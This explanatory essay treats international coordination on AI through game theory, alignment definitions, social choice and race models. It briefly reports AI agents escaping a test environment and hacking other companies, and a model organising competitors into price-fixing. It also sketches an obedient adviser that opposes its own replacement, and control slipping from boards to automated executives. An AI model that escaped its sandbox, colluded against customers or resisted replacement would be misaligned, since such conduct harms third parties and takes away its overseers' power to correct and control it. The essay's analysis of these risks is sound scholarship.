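# International Coordination Among States and Firms as a Condition for Beneficial AI

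## What coordination means and who would have to coordinate

International coordination on artificial intelligence is the attempt by states and companies to jointly manage the development of advanced AI through treaties, shared standards, inspections or mutual restraint. Governments have tried something similar with nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the ozone layer, with mixed results. The dispute over AI is about whether such coordination is possible and whether a careful company or country could get a good outcome without it.

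In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support joint work with other countries on technical and institutional ways to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI systems take over more of AI research. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic. In theory, as DT Next's *Slowdown feasibility* pointed out, the leading developers could slow down whenever they liked, but the signatories say that every company and every country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI did pause its own model training that summer, after its agents escaped a test environment and hacked other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A company can therefore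 pause alone, but keeping up the pause for a year while rivals continue would be harder.

The signatories are worried partly about alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals or values that people mean it to pursue. Researchers disagree about how well current methods will work as frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) improves. The rest of the signatories' worry is about coordination with other people. Coordination means several actors adjusting what they do so that the joint result is better than if each acted alone. The result may be better only for those actors. Companies that fix prices coordinate at their customers' expense, and *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) notes that antitrust law exists to stop them. From outside, a slowdown that prevents a public disaster can look much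 like one that protects incumbents from a new competitor.

An agreement also has to hold when parties are tempted to break it. Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping the agreement, and enforcement is what happens to a party that breaks it or stays outside it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) distinguishes verification, which provides information, from enforcement, which changes the payoffs. Which of the two an agreement needs depends on the game the developers are playing.

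### Two games

Take two developers, A and B. Each chooses once between being careful (testing, waiting, building safeguards) and going fast, and neither knows what the other will choose. The numbers stand for how good each outcome is for the developer concerned, all things counted, with A's number first. Here is the prisoner's dilemma:

| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
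| A goes fast | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by going fast. So A goes fast whatever B does, B reasons the same way, and they get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains that each player's own payoffs are enough to produce this result, so A does not need to know how B values the outcomes.

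The stag hunt is named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases rabbits catches nothing.

| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A goes fast | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Going fast against a careful rival now brings 3, which is less than the 4 from also being careful. If A thinks B will be careful with probability *p*, being careful is worth 4*p* to A and going fast is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*, so being careful is better when *p* is above two thirds. In the prisoner's dilemma, being careful is worth 3*p* and going fast is worth 1 + 3*p*, so going fast is better whatever the value of *p*. Even if B made A certain that it would be careful, A would still go fast, to get 4 instead of 3.

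The prisoner's dilemma therefore needs enforcement. Suppose an outside authority fines any developer that goes fast 1.5 points. Going fast now earns 2.5 against a careful rival and −0.5 against a fast one, while being careful still earns 3 and 0, so both developers choose to be careful. Any fine above 1 has this effect. If inspectors catch only half the breaches, the fine has to exceed 2 to have the same expected effect, so weaker verification requires larger fines.

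In the stag hunt, an inspector who could confirm that the other side was being careful would be enough, even with no power to punish. But enough assurance can still be hard to get. If the payoff for being careful alone drops from 0 to −10, as it might for a government that feared military defeat, A needs to be more than 92% sure that B will be careful before being careful is A's better choice.

Askell and colleagues, who were working at OpenAI at the time, list five things that make cooperation between AI companies more likely. One is trust, the *p* in the sums above. The other four correspond to the cells of the table: a bigger gain when everyone is careful, a smaller loss from being careful alone, a smaller gain from cheating, and a bigger loss when everyone cheats. They also note that any adjustment that solves the prisoner's dilemma would solve the stag hunt too, but the reverse is not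 always true.

Repetition can make cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep the agreement without an outside authority compelling it. Suppose A and B face the same choice repeatedly, and each will go fast forever once the other has done so. With the numbers above, cheating gains 1 point now and loses 2 points in every later round, so it stops being worthwhile once the chance of another round reaches one third. This depends on cheating being visible and on the parties expecting further rounds. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid AI progress would make the contest more like a single round. A developer that expects recursive self-improvement (AI systems doing the work that produces more capable AI systems, with little or no human involvement) to settle the contest next year has little reason to fear retaliation the year after.

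Axios called the developers' situation the "classic prisoner's dilemma", but public statements cannot show whether it is that or a stag hunt. In both tables a developer can truthfully say that it would prefer everyone to slow down, but only in the stag hunt can it truthfully add that it would slow down if the others did. A less hopeful possibility is the pattern that game theorists call Deadlock, which appears in the race game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). In each round of that game, two players who both cut corners do better than two who both play safe. Over the whole race, the safe pair earn 59 each and the unsafe pair earn 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster, so the unsafe pair come out ahead unless the risk exceeds about 13%. The figures are invented, but a developer that thought the risk was that low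 would not want a mutual slowdown.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to argue from the prisoner's dilemma to the stag hunt by changing the payoffs. They start from what they take to be the view of people who favour a race to artificial general intelligence, or AGI (systems at least as capable as the most competent humans at every cognitive task). On that view, mutual restraint is worth 3, mutual racing 2, racing alone 4 and holding back alone 0. They lower mutual racing to 1 because of the catastrophic risks, which gives the same payoffs as the prisoner's dilemma above. Then they lower racing alone from 4 to 3, since the winner may not get a decisive strategic advantage (enough of a lead to dominate everyone else). Finally, they raise mutual restraint from 3 to 5 for the gains that cooperation would bring, which makes the game a stag hunt.

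The conclusion depends almost entirely on the last step. They write that racing no longer dominates after the previous step, but it still weakly dominates, because it does as well as restraint against a restrained rival and better against a racing one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes such a game as a weak prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting still seems the rational choice. The conclusion therefore rests on that 5, which assumes that cooperation would work well, and this is close to what is in dispute.

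### Free-riding on other people's caution

With more players, the prisoner's dilemma becomes the free-rider problem. It arises with public goods, which nobody can be kept from using and which one person's use doesn't diminish. Clean air is the usual example. As *Free Riders* explains, someone who keeps driving while the neighbours leave their cars at home still breathes the cleaner air. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes failing to contribute resources from failing to hold back, as with pollution. Both can happen in AI. Published safety research is a contribution that any developer can use for free. Slowing development is a form of restraint that lowers the risk of catastrophe for everyone, including companies that don't slow down.

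AI development differs from air pollution in two ways. First, one driver's exhaust is too slight for anyone to notice, so shame and reciprocity do little to reduce it. Only a handful of developers work at the frontier, and they watch one another closely, which is encouraging. An older version of the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry argues that when there are only two parties and they can settle whether to act together, neither can free ride unless the other is altruistic. Second, one extra car does not spoil a city's air, but a developer that presses ahead takes the lead and can undo the restraint of all the others, because much of the danger comes from the most capable system anyone has built.

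Drug companies gain by being first too, and they do not compete to skip trials. The most plausible reason, according to Askell and colleagues, is that regulation, liability and customers have together made unsafe products expensive for the people who sell them. Within one country that amounts to enforcement. Across borders it is weaker, since a company that dislikes the rules in one place can move, and governments may end up competing to attract it. (They wrote this in 2019. Moving is harder for a developer that depends on enormous data centres, though it can still choose where to build the next one.)

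### The actors

The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* recounts that by September 2026 the heads of all but Meta had publicly backed some form of restraint. Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Several of these companies publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Axios reports a fear among US companies and policymakers that Chinese open-weight models are closing the gap and spreading advanced capabilities beyond anyone's control. A developer cannot recall a model once its weights are public, so an agreement has to apply before release.

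The governments of the United States and China can license, inspect and punish developers on their own territory, which no company can do to a rival. But they also compete with each other, much as the companies do. President Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, so the employees' request went to a government with its own reasons for speed. An agreement between the two governments would also not be enough if they left their companies alone. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that in role-played AI races, a race could start purely between companies, especially where states gave them broad autonomy and ignored the risks.

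A few firms control the production of the chips used to train and run AI. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the most advanced lithography machines that TSMC relies on. None of these firms builds frontier models on the scale of OpenAI or Google, but each could slow down every company that does, and the US government already uses that leverage against China through export controls. Chips also matter for verification. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that large computing clusters are relatively easy to monitor, although more efficient algorithms may reduce the need for them.

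Most states use AI but have no frontier developer to restrain, so a slowdown could go ahead without them, at least until one of them hosted a developer avoiding the rules elsewhere. They would still suffer from a catastrophe they had no part in causing. Their weak position matters even more for how the gains from AI are divided.

### Three readings of "condition"

Calling coordination a condition for beneficial AI can mean that it is necessary for avoiding catastrophe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum come close to this claim, though they say only that success without coordination is "unlikely". They argue that if states cannot agree, and AGI promises dominance to whoever holds it, racing is one of the few ways left for a state to protect itself. They also argue that most remedies for the risks work only if several or all of the relevant actors adopt them.

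Coordination may not always be necessary. A developer far enough ahead has less reason to trade safety for speed, as Askell and colleagues acknowledge, so one very dominant and very careful actor might manage alone. Even if coordination is necessary, it may not be enough. In the simulated races, players who had agreed to slow down and kept their word typically still rolled dice to determine the ending, partly because they could have failed to solve the technical safety problem anyway.

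It can also mean that coordination is necessary for sharing the benefits fairly. This is a separate claim, because the dominant careful developer's lead removes the pressure to cut corners but leaves everyone else dependent on its generosity. Lower catastrophic risk is a public good, so nobody can be excluded from it, but an owner can withhold income from AI, access to the best models and military advantage. A pact between the United States and China could prevent a disaster and still leave most countries with very little of the benefit.

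The modest reading is that coordination is merely helpful. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives this reading its best support by modeling two profit-seeking firms with no government over them. When the risk of disaster is high enough, holding back can be each firm's best policy, but racing forever cannot. At intermediate risk the firms may settle into either pattern, and at low risk they race.

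Formal agreements might therefore add little if the firms know that the danger is high. But in the model, a disaster costs the firms only their own future profits, so their self-interest does not protect the public from risks that they would race despite but that could be far too large for everyone else. Restraint is also harder to sustain when each firm can hide its latest internal capabilities from the other, so verification would be useful even between firms that both had good reason to hold back.

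## Is aligning AI a different problem from aligning people?

The games above model developers deciding how carefully to build AI, but not the AI itself. Even if the technical work goes well and every developer's system does what its owner wants, those systems can still harm other people. The most widely used definition of alignment allows for this.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI, wrote in 2018 that an AI is aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants, a definition known as intent alignment. A system that is trying to do this still counts as aligned if it makes a mistake. The definition does not restrict who the operator can be, so a hospital, an army and a gang of fraudsters could each have an aligned system.

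### Whose intent counts

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, separate two kinds of alignment. A system is directly aligned when it pursues its operator's goals, whatever that does to other people. It is socially aligned when it also takes account of the welfare of everyone it affects. (Direct alignment is roughly Christiano's intent alignment, except that Korinek and Balwit also want the system to carry the goal out properly.)

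In one of their examples, a man called Mark builds a recommendation model that maximises engagement on a social network, and the model makes users more politically polarised. If this dismays Mark, direct alignment has failed, because he gave the model too narrow a goal. If he finds out and carries on anyway, direct alignment has succeeded and social alignment has failed. The model and its effects are the same in both cases and only Mark's wishes differ, so an engineer couldn't tell which problem it has by inspecting the model alone.

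Economists call the polarisation an externality, meaning an uncompensated effect on people who did not agree to it. Suppose the model earns Mark 10 and does 15 worth of harm to everyone else. He runs it, and if better engineering raises his gain to 12, he has even more reason to, though the harm is still 15. A tax of 15 would make him switch it off. If the harm were only 5, a tax of 5 would leave him running it, which is the right result because the gain exceeds the harm. Korinek and Balwit favour taxes over bans in cases like this, where society wants to reduce an activity but not eliminate it.

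Korinek and Balwit think social alignment generally needs outside intervention, because Mark will not tax himself. The builder of a system has a strong incentive to make it do what he wants. He has much less incentive to find out whom else it hurts, and if nobody can see inside the system, he can hide the harm. A perfectly altruistic operator would be an exception, but Korinek and Balwit are wary even of him, because he would become a well-meaning dictator if he was wrong about what other people want and no democratic process could correct him.

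Their remedies include compulsory impact assessments, like the environmental assessments governments require before building an airport, and rules that apply to the AI system itself as well as to its owner. Regulating the system itself has a practical advantage, because a regulator can test one lending algorithm for bias more easily than it can test several hundred loan officers.

All this assumes that somebody above the operator can impose the tax or the rule. Within a country, the government can. Korinek and Balwit point out that a system can be socially aligned at one level and misaligned at the next. A military AI may serve the citizens of the country that owns it and threaten neighboring countries. In that case, the government is the operator. They think that people everywhere could agree on a few goals, such as avoiding human extinction. But no world body can tax a government that disregards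 these goals, so social alignment at this level needs international coordination.

### Two obedient advisers

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, two careful developers get 3 each, two fast ones get 1 each, and a fast developer facing a careful one gets 4 while the careful one gets 0. Each developer could have a perfectly aligned AI adviser whose only goal is to maximize that developer's payoff.

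Going fast still gives A one point more whatever B does, so A's adviser recommends it. B's adviser recommends the same for the same reason, and each developer gets 1 point. Neither adviser has malfunctioned or deceived anyone. More capable advisers would not help, because going fast is the better choice even for a developer that can perfectly predict its rival's move. They might make things slightly worse, because a human manager sometimes holds back out of decency or confusion, and a capable adviser would persuade him to go fast.

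Each adviser could instead maximise its owner's payoff plus the rival's payoff multiplied by a weight *w*. Against a careful rival, being careful then scores 3 + 3*w* and going fast scores 4. Against a fast rival, being careful scores 4*w* and going fast scores 1 + *w*. When *w* is above one third, being careful scores higher in both cases, so both advisers recommend it and the developers get 3 each. With equal weight (*w* = 1), being careful scores 6 to 4 against a careful rival and 4 to 2 against a fast one.

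However, each developer has to choose whether to install an impartial adviser. If A installs one and B keeps an obedient one, A gets 0 and B gets 4. If both install them, each gets 3, and if neither does, each gets 1. These are the payoffs of the original game, so choosing an adviser is also a prisoner's dilemma, and an obedient adviser would recommend against its own replacement. A rule requiring both developers to use impartial advisers would fix this if each could check that the other had complied, but better alignment research cannot supply that rule.

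Obedient advisers do better in the stag hunt, where each developer already wants to be careful if the other will be, but neither is sure the other will. Advisers that could exchange reliable evidence about their owners' plans would remove that doubt without changing anyone's goals.

### Many people, many systems

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, would call the two advisers a case of multi/multi delegation. They classify situations by the number of human stakeholders who delegate a task, listed first, and the number of AI systems that take it on. A company or a ministry can count as one stakeholder if it is united enough to act like one.

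In single/single delegation, one stakeholder relies on one system. Critch and Krueger compare it to a chief executive who gives work to an employee. She has to understand what he can do, explain what she wants, and be able to cancel his building pass if he starts behaving erratically. Most technical alignment research deals with this case.

In single/multi delegation, one stakeholder runs a whole fleet of systems. Nobody disagrees about the goal, but procedures that are safe for one system may be unsafe for all of them together. A hospital can cope when one doctor takes a sick day and cannot cope when they all take the same one. Shutting down most of a fleet can be worse than shutting down none of it, if the few agents still running depend on the rest. (Critch and Krueger's comparison is with pilots taking off while the air traffic controllers are on strike.)

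In multi/single delegation, several stakeholders share one system and may want different things from it. Serving them all is harder than serving one owner, but sharing could also reduce the pressure to race, since an institute that already has a say in its rival's system has less need to build its own first. Critch and Krueger suggest that two institutes might give each other some direct control over how they use a new technology. The simplest version is a computer that will not run until several people have entered their passwords. But if one party can stop the system alone, it may do so often enough to make sharing pointless.

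Multi/multi delegation involves many stakeholders and many systems. Driverless cars are an everyday example. Each car has to protect its own passengers well enough to keep them as customers, while respecting the people in the other cars. A thousand cars that all do this competently can still produce a traffic jam.

Critch and Krueger argue that if one owner succeeded in aligning one system, there would soon be many owners and many systems. Outsiders would want a share in anything so powerful, and its creators might disagree about how to use it. They could also make money by selling copies, and rival laboratories would try to reproduce it. This is their "multiplicity thesis", and it means that a breakthrough in ordinary alignment could do harm, because a developer that trusts its own system will release it sooner, before people have worked out how such systems will interact.

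Critch and Krueger's historical evidence for the danger is fairly thin. They cite the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when competing firms' trading algorithms helped cause a sudden plunge in the American stock market. But prices recovered the same day, and regulators later introduced new trading halts, so people fixed this multi/multi problem after it happened. Critch and Krueger respond to this sort of reassurance by arguing that nobody can learn from an error that causes human extinction. They also present the case for optimism, citing the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and engineers' informal agreement on the internet's protocols, and they decline to predict which kind of history AI will follow.

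Critch later gave a more detailed story, in comments on the forum LessWrong, about how obedient systems could produce a result nobody chose. A company puts an automated chief executive, closely aligned with the board, in charge. At first the board checks in regularly and corrects any decisions it dislikes. The check-ins slow the company down, so the board orders fewer. The system might warn that its decisions will now match the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to carry on. Other boards are doing the same, and all of them wish the others would stop. They never agree to stop together, partly because of antitrust law.

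Someone in the same discussion asked why an aligned executive couldn't keep the company competitive and still let the shareholders decide what to do with the proceeds, since looking after human interests should be only a small disadvantage in the long run. Critch agrees about the long run but thinks the disadvantage is larger early on, when organisations that want only to acquire more resources can overtake those that want anything else. Most of the argument depends on the size of this disadvantage, which nobody has measured. A company would probably keep the check-ins if they slowed it by 1%, but probably not if they halved its speed.

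The story also doesn't quite show perfectly aligned systems causing a disaster. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree, and his automated executive is less aligned with the board at the end than at the start. The board itself gave up that alignment through a series of orders that each made sense given what its rivals were doing. As Critch admits, technical research could make a board less tempted to skip check-ins by making them quick and easy. It would not remove the competition that made speed so valuable.

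### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from companies to whole societies. It argues that economies and governments serve people even moderately well partly because people can vote, strike and boycott, but more because these institutions depend on people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, so the economy mostly consists of people producing things for other people. States also need citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

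AI could remove this dependence without any system rebelling. Firms that insist on human oversight lose business to firms that don't. Governments automate their armies and ministries because other governments are doing it. A state that lives off taxes on AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, and if it has automated its police, it also has less reason to fear them. At first people might grow richer while losing influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In the extreme case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some can no longer afford necessities.

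The obvious remedy is redistribution, in which a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. The paper objects that this would make citizens dependent on the state instead of on employers, at a time when the state has less need of them. It compares this with countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments can ignore their people. Norway is one exception. It has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy, though it was a democracy before it found the oil. Democratic institutions may therefore last for some time after the economic reasons for them have weakened, which would give people time to act.

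Whether they would use the time depends on coordination. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If governments could interrupt that progress when they saw their citizens losing influence, they could stop the loss. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to be hard, because companies that profit from automation will spend some of the profits on influencing politics and culture, and because a country that keeps humans in charge of its defence may fall behind those that do not. They conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient, though they do not claim it is useless. They acknowledge that nobody yet has a plausible plan for stopping the loss of influence that such alignment would not prevent.

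### If nobody can steer the system

All the stories so far assume that AI systems do roughly what their owners want. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think this is the part most likely to fail. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would kill everyone if anybody built it with current methods. *Aligned to whom?*, part of the book's online supplement, calls the question in its title thorny but moot at present. It argues that disagreements about which goal would be best do not yet matter, because developers cannot reliably put any particular goal into an AI.

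They also think the question is harmful because it encourages leaders to see superintelligence as a prize whose winner decides what happens next, and so to race for it. They call superintelligence "a suicide button, and not a genie in a lamp". They advise governments to decide first whether to rush ahead, and to decide later what anyone should do with a safe superintelligence. A ban would then require only that people share the wish not to die, even if they disagree about religion, politics or the good life.

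Critch and Krueger partly accept this claim about what has to come first. They call single/single alignment the "first and simplest prerequisite", without which the harder cases are very unlikely to go well. But putting steering first does not remove the need for coordination, since the international ban that Yudkowsky and Soares propose would itself require ambitious coordination. That ban would depend on agreement about facts rather than values.

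The prisoner's dilemma can show how much agreement about the facts a ban would require. Suppose that any race brings a probability *q* of a catastrophe that counts as −100 for both sides, and that the old payoffs apply if there is no catastrophe. Going fast against a careful rival is then worth 4(1 − *q*) − 100*q*, or 4 − 104*q*. This beats the 3 from mutual care only if *q* is below about 1%. So a government that puts the risk at 2% would rather be careful if its rival is careful too.

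If the rival is racing anyway, and one more racer adds nothing to the risk, the government does better by racing too, since it still gains 1 if both sides survive. The game has become a stag hunt. The −100 is arbitrary, and a larger loss would lower the threshold further. But if these assumptions are roughly right, Yudkowsky and Soares only need to persuade each major government that there is a modest risk and that the other governments believe this too, without convincing anyone that doom is nearly certain.

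If people learn how to steer AI, Yudkowsky and Soares would answer "aligned to whom?" with coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and were more the kind of people they wished to be. It would act where those wishes converged, and look for shared higher-level principles where people still disagreed. Yudkowsky and Soares would include all living humans, mainly because that is the obvious default on which people who disagree could settle. They regard arguing about it today as a distraction.

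### Combining values

It would stop being a distraction as soon as steering worked. Suppose three governments share an aligned AI system that has found a powerful new method of designing drugs, which somebody could also use to design poisons. They can tell the system to publish the method openly, license it to approved laboratories, or keep it secret. They rank the options like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
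|---|---|---|---|
| Government 1 | Open | Licensed | Secret |
| Government 2 | Licensed | Secret | Open |
| Government 3 | Secret | Open | Licensed |

Governments 1 and 3 prefer open publication to licensing, governments 1 and 2 prefer licensing to secrecy, and governments 2 and 3 prefer secrecy to open publication. Each option therefore loses to another by two votes to one, and the majority's preferences form a cycle even though each government's own ranking is consistent. If the governments vote on two options first and then put the winner against the third, whichever option enters last will win, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the outcome.

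As Korinek and Balwit recount, the Marquis de Condorcet noticed the circle in 1785, and Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that the problem extends well beyond majority voting. Arrow considered rules that turn every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. He set two modest conditions. The group should prefer one option to another if everyone does, and its ranking of any two options should depend only on how people rank those two. He proved that the only rules that satisfy both conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's strict preferences always prevail.

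The three governments are enough to show how this happens. A consistent ranking must go against at least one of the three majorities. Suppose the rule goes against the majority that prefers open publication to licensing, and ranks licensing at least level with open publication, as only government 2 wishes. By Arrow's second condition, it must do this whenever government 2 stands alone on that pair. Now suppose all three governments come to prefer secrecy to licensing, while governments 1 and 3 still prefer open publication to licensing and government 2 still does not. The rule must rank secrecy above licensing, because everyone agrees on that, and licensing at least level with open publication, so it must rank secrecy above open publication. Government 2 therefore gets the result it wants on secrecy and open publication, whatever governments 1 and 3 think about that pair. Repeating the step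 with other pairs shows that government 2 decides all of them.

Giving points for each place doesn't solve the problem, because it breaks Arrow's second condition. With 2 points for a first choice and 1 for a second, all three options score 3. If government 2 moves secrecy above licensing and changes nothing else, secrecy has 4 points, open publication 3 and licensing 2. Open publication is now ahead of licensing, although no government has changed its ranking of those two. The points system also gives each government a reason to lie about its ranking.

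Arrow's theorem rules out a complete ranking built in this way, but it does not make social alignment impossible. Korinek and Balwit suggest doing without a complete ranking. An AI system could follow the preferences that nearly everybody shares and leave the rest to politics or individual freedom. If the three governments had a fourth option, sending the method to terrorists, they would all rank it last despite the circle among the other three options. But larger groups agree about less. Humanity as a whole may agree on little more than avoiding catastrophe, which is enough for the purposes of Yudkowsky and Soares but gives almost no guidance on how to share the benefits.

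In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, looked for fair principles that people could endorse on reflection while still disagreeing about ethics, rather than for the one true morality. He suggested three ways to find them. The first is to start from what different moral traditions already share, perhaps a core of human rights. The second is John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own place in society. The third is voting and other methods of social choice, where Arrow's problem returns. The veil avoids that problem by hiding the differences that people would otherwise vote on. But governments don't bargain this way, since the United States and China know which of them has more chips, and both would still have to accept a fair principle.

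### AI as a negotiator

Aligned AI might help them accept it. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), by Allan Dafoe and colleagues, sets out a research programme for building systems that are good at finding joint gains by understanding other parties, communicating with them, making credible commitments and supporting institutions. Critch and Krueger describe a similar use, in which an AI mediates negotiations. Negotiators would have to trust the mediator a great deal, but they could tell it privately what they want and fear, and it could look for a plan that every side prefers to no deal, without revealing one side's secrets to another.

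AI might be able to make commitments that human negotiators cannot. Critch and Krueger point to work on programs that can read each other's source code. Suppose A lets a program choose for it in the prisoner's dilemma, and the program is careful if B's program is an exact copy of itself and goes fast otherwise. If B submits a copy, both developers get 3. If B submits anything else, A's program goes fast and B gets at most 1. B therefore submits a copy out of self-interest, even in a single round with no outside authority to impose fines. The obedient advisers above recommended going fast because neither could bind its owner. With readable code, they could recommend making this commitment instead.

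However, B must be sure that the code it reads is the code that runs, and that A's leaders won't override it at the last moment. B therefore has to verify A's computers instead of trusting A's intentions, which may be an easier problem but still has to be solved.

Experiments with AI agents are less encouraging than the theory. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had language models play a repeated public goods game in which they could pay to punish free-riders. Some conventional models kept cooperation high, while reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 series did much worse. Those models are now old and the stakes were imaginary, but the result counts against the hope that better reasoning alone leads to cooperation. In February 2026 Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run simulated vending-machine businesses, reported that Anthropic's Claude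 Opus 4.6, instructed to make as much money as possible, had organised its competitors into fixing prices. The agents coordinated well, but at the simulated customers' expense.

Using AI to monitor an agreement raises a similar worry about whom the AI serves. Critch and Krueger imagine systems that watch for dangerous technology or approaching conflict and warn human authorities, or that can order other AI systems to shut down. Such a monitor would be well suited to spying on rivals or crippling them, so Critch and Krueger expect strong pressure to include a wide range of countries in running it. They warn that if those countries cannot agree on who controls the monitor, nobody may ever build it.

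## How rivalry and fragmentation affect safety

In the games described so far, each developer chooses between being careful and being fast, but real developers decide how much to test and how long to wait, with particular rivals in mind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled that decision, and later models of AI races have built on it.

### A race between two teams

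Each team in the model has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. It then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions take time. The team with the higher score builds the first powerful AI, and the race ends. The chance that this AI works then depends only on the winner's safety level. If that level is 0.7, there is a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of a disaster that hurts everyone.

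A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 it does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out higher values, at which a team would prefer the disaster. (The Cold War slogan "better dead than Red" implies one.)

*µ* determines how much skill matters relative to recklessness. If *µ* is 1, the least capable team possible can tie with the most capable by taking no precautions while the other takes all of them. If *µ* is close to 0, skill barely matters and neither team takes any precautions. The figures below use *µ* = 1 unless stated otherwise.

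How much safety each team chooses depends on what it knows about the teams' capabilities. If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose the same safety level and each has an even chance of winning. Cutting safety by one percentage point raises a team's chance of winning by one point, and winning instead of losing is worth the safety level times *e*. But half the time the team would have won anyway, and the cut only adds risk. The gain and the loss balance when safety times *e* equals one half. So at *e* = 1 both teams choose 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%, while at *e* = 0.5 both choose complete safety.

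Now suppose each team knows only its own capability, and *e* is 1. In equilibrium, each sets its safety at half its capability, so A chooses 0.4 and B chooses 0.25. As far as A knows, B's score is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, so at a safety level *s* A wins with probability 2(0.8 − *s*). A's chance of both winning and succeeding is therefore 2*s*(0.8 − *s*), which is highest at *s* = 0.4, so A cannot do better by changing its safety level. A wins, and because its safety level is 0.4, the risk of disaster is 60%.

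If both teams know both capabilities, A has to choose a safety level at which B gains nothing by overtaking it. At *e* = 0.5 that level is 0.6, which gives A a score of 0.2. To beat that score, B would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3, and winning would then be worth just under 0.3 to B. Letting A win is worth half of 0.6, or 0.3, so B stays behind. If A had chosen a safety level of 0.8, B could have won with a level just under 0.5, and would have preferred that to the 0.4 it would get from letting A win. B never overtakes A, but the threat that it might lowers A's safety level by 0.4. At *e* = 1 the threat is greater, and A's safety level falls to 0.3.

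Averaged over all the capabilities that the two teams might have, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| | Neither knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

These results are not forecasts, and the direction of the effects is more believable than their size. An enmity of 1 is extreme for two American companies whose staff move between them, though perhaps not for two governments that each expect the other to use AI to dominate the world. In the model, lower enmity always reduces the risk, and ignorance is always the safest state, a result Armstrong and colleagues call an information hazard.

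More teams usually make the race more dangerous. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and *e* is 1, the risk is 50% with two teams, 80% with five and 90% with ten. A team with nine rivals is unlikely to win even if it takes more care, so it has little to lose by cutting safety. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 67% to 83%, because the second-best team is likely to be closer to the best.

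Adding teams lowers the risk only in a narrow case, when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. At *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 6, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks with safety and a weak team is less likely to finish first among five. Armstrong and colleagues still advise encouraging projects to merge, building trust between the rest, and steering research towards methods in which recklessness brings little advantage.

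### What rivals know about each other

In that model the higher score always wins, which is unrealistic for research. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the race. A's chance of winning becomes 1/(1 + exp(−*m* × lead)), where the lead is A's score minus B's and *m* is the race's decisiveness. With a lead of 0.1, A wins 52% of the time when *m* is 1, 65% when it is 6 and 88% when it is 20. The risk of disaster generally rises with decisiveness, because cutting corners on safety improves a competitor's chance of winning more when a small lead is likely to decide the race.

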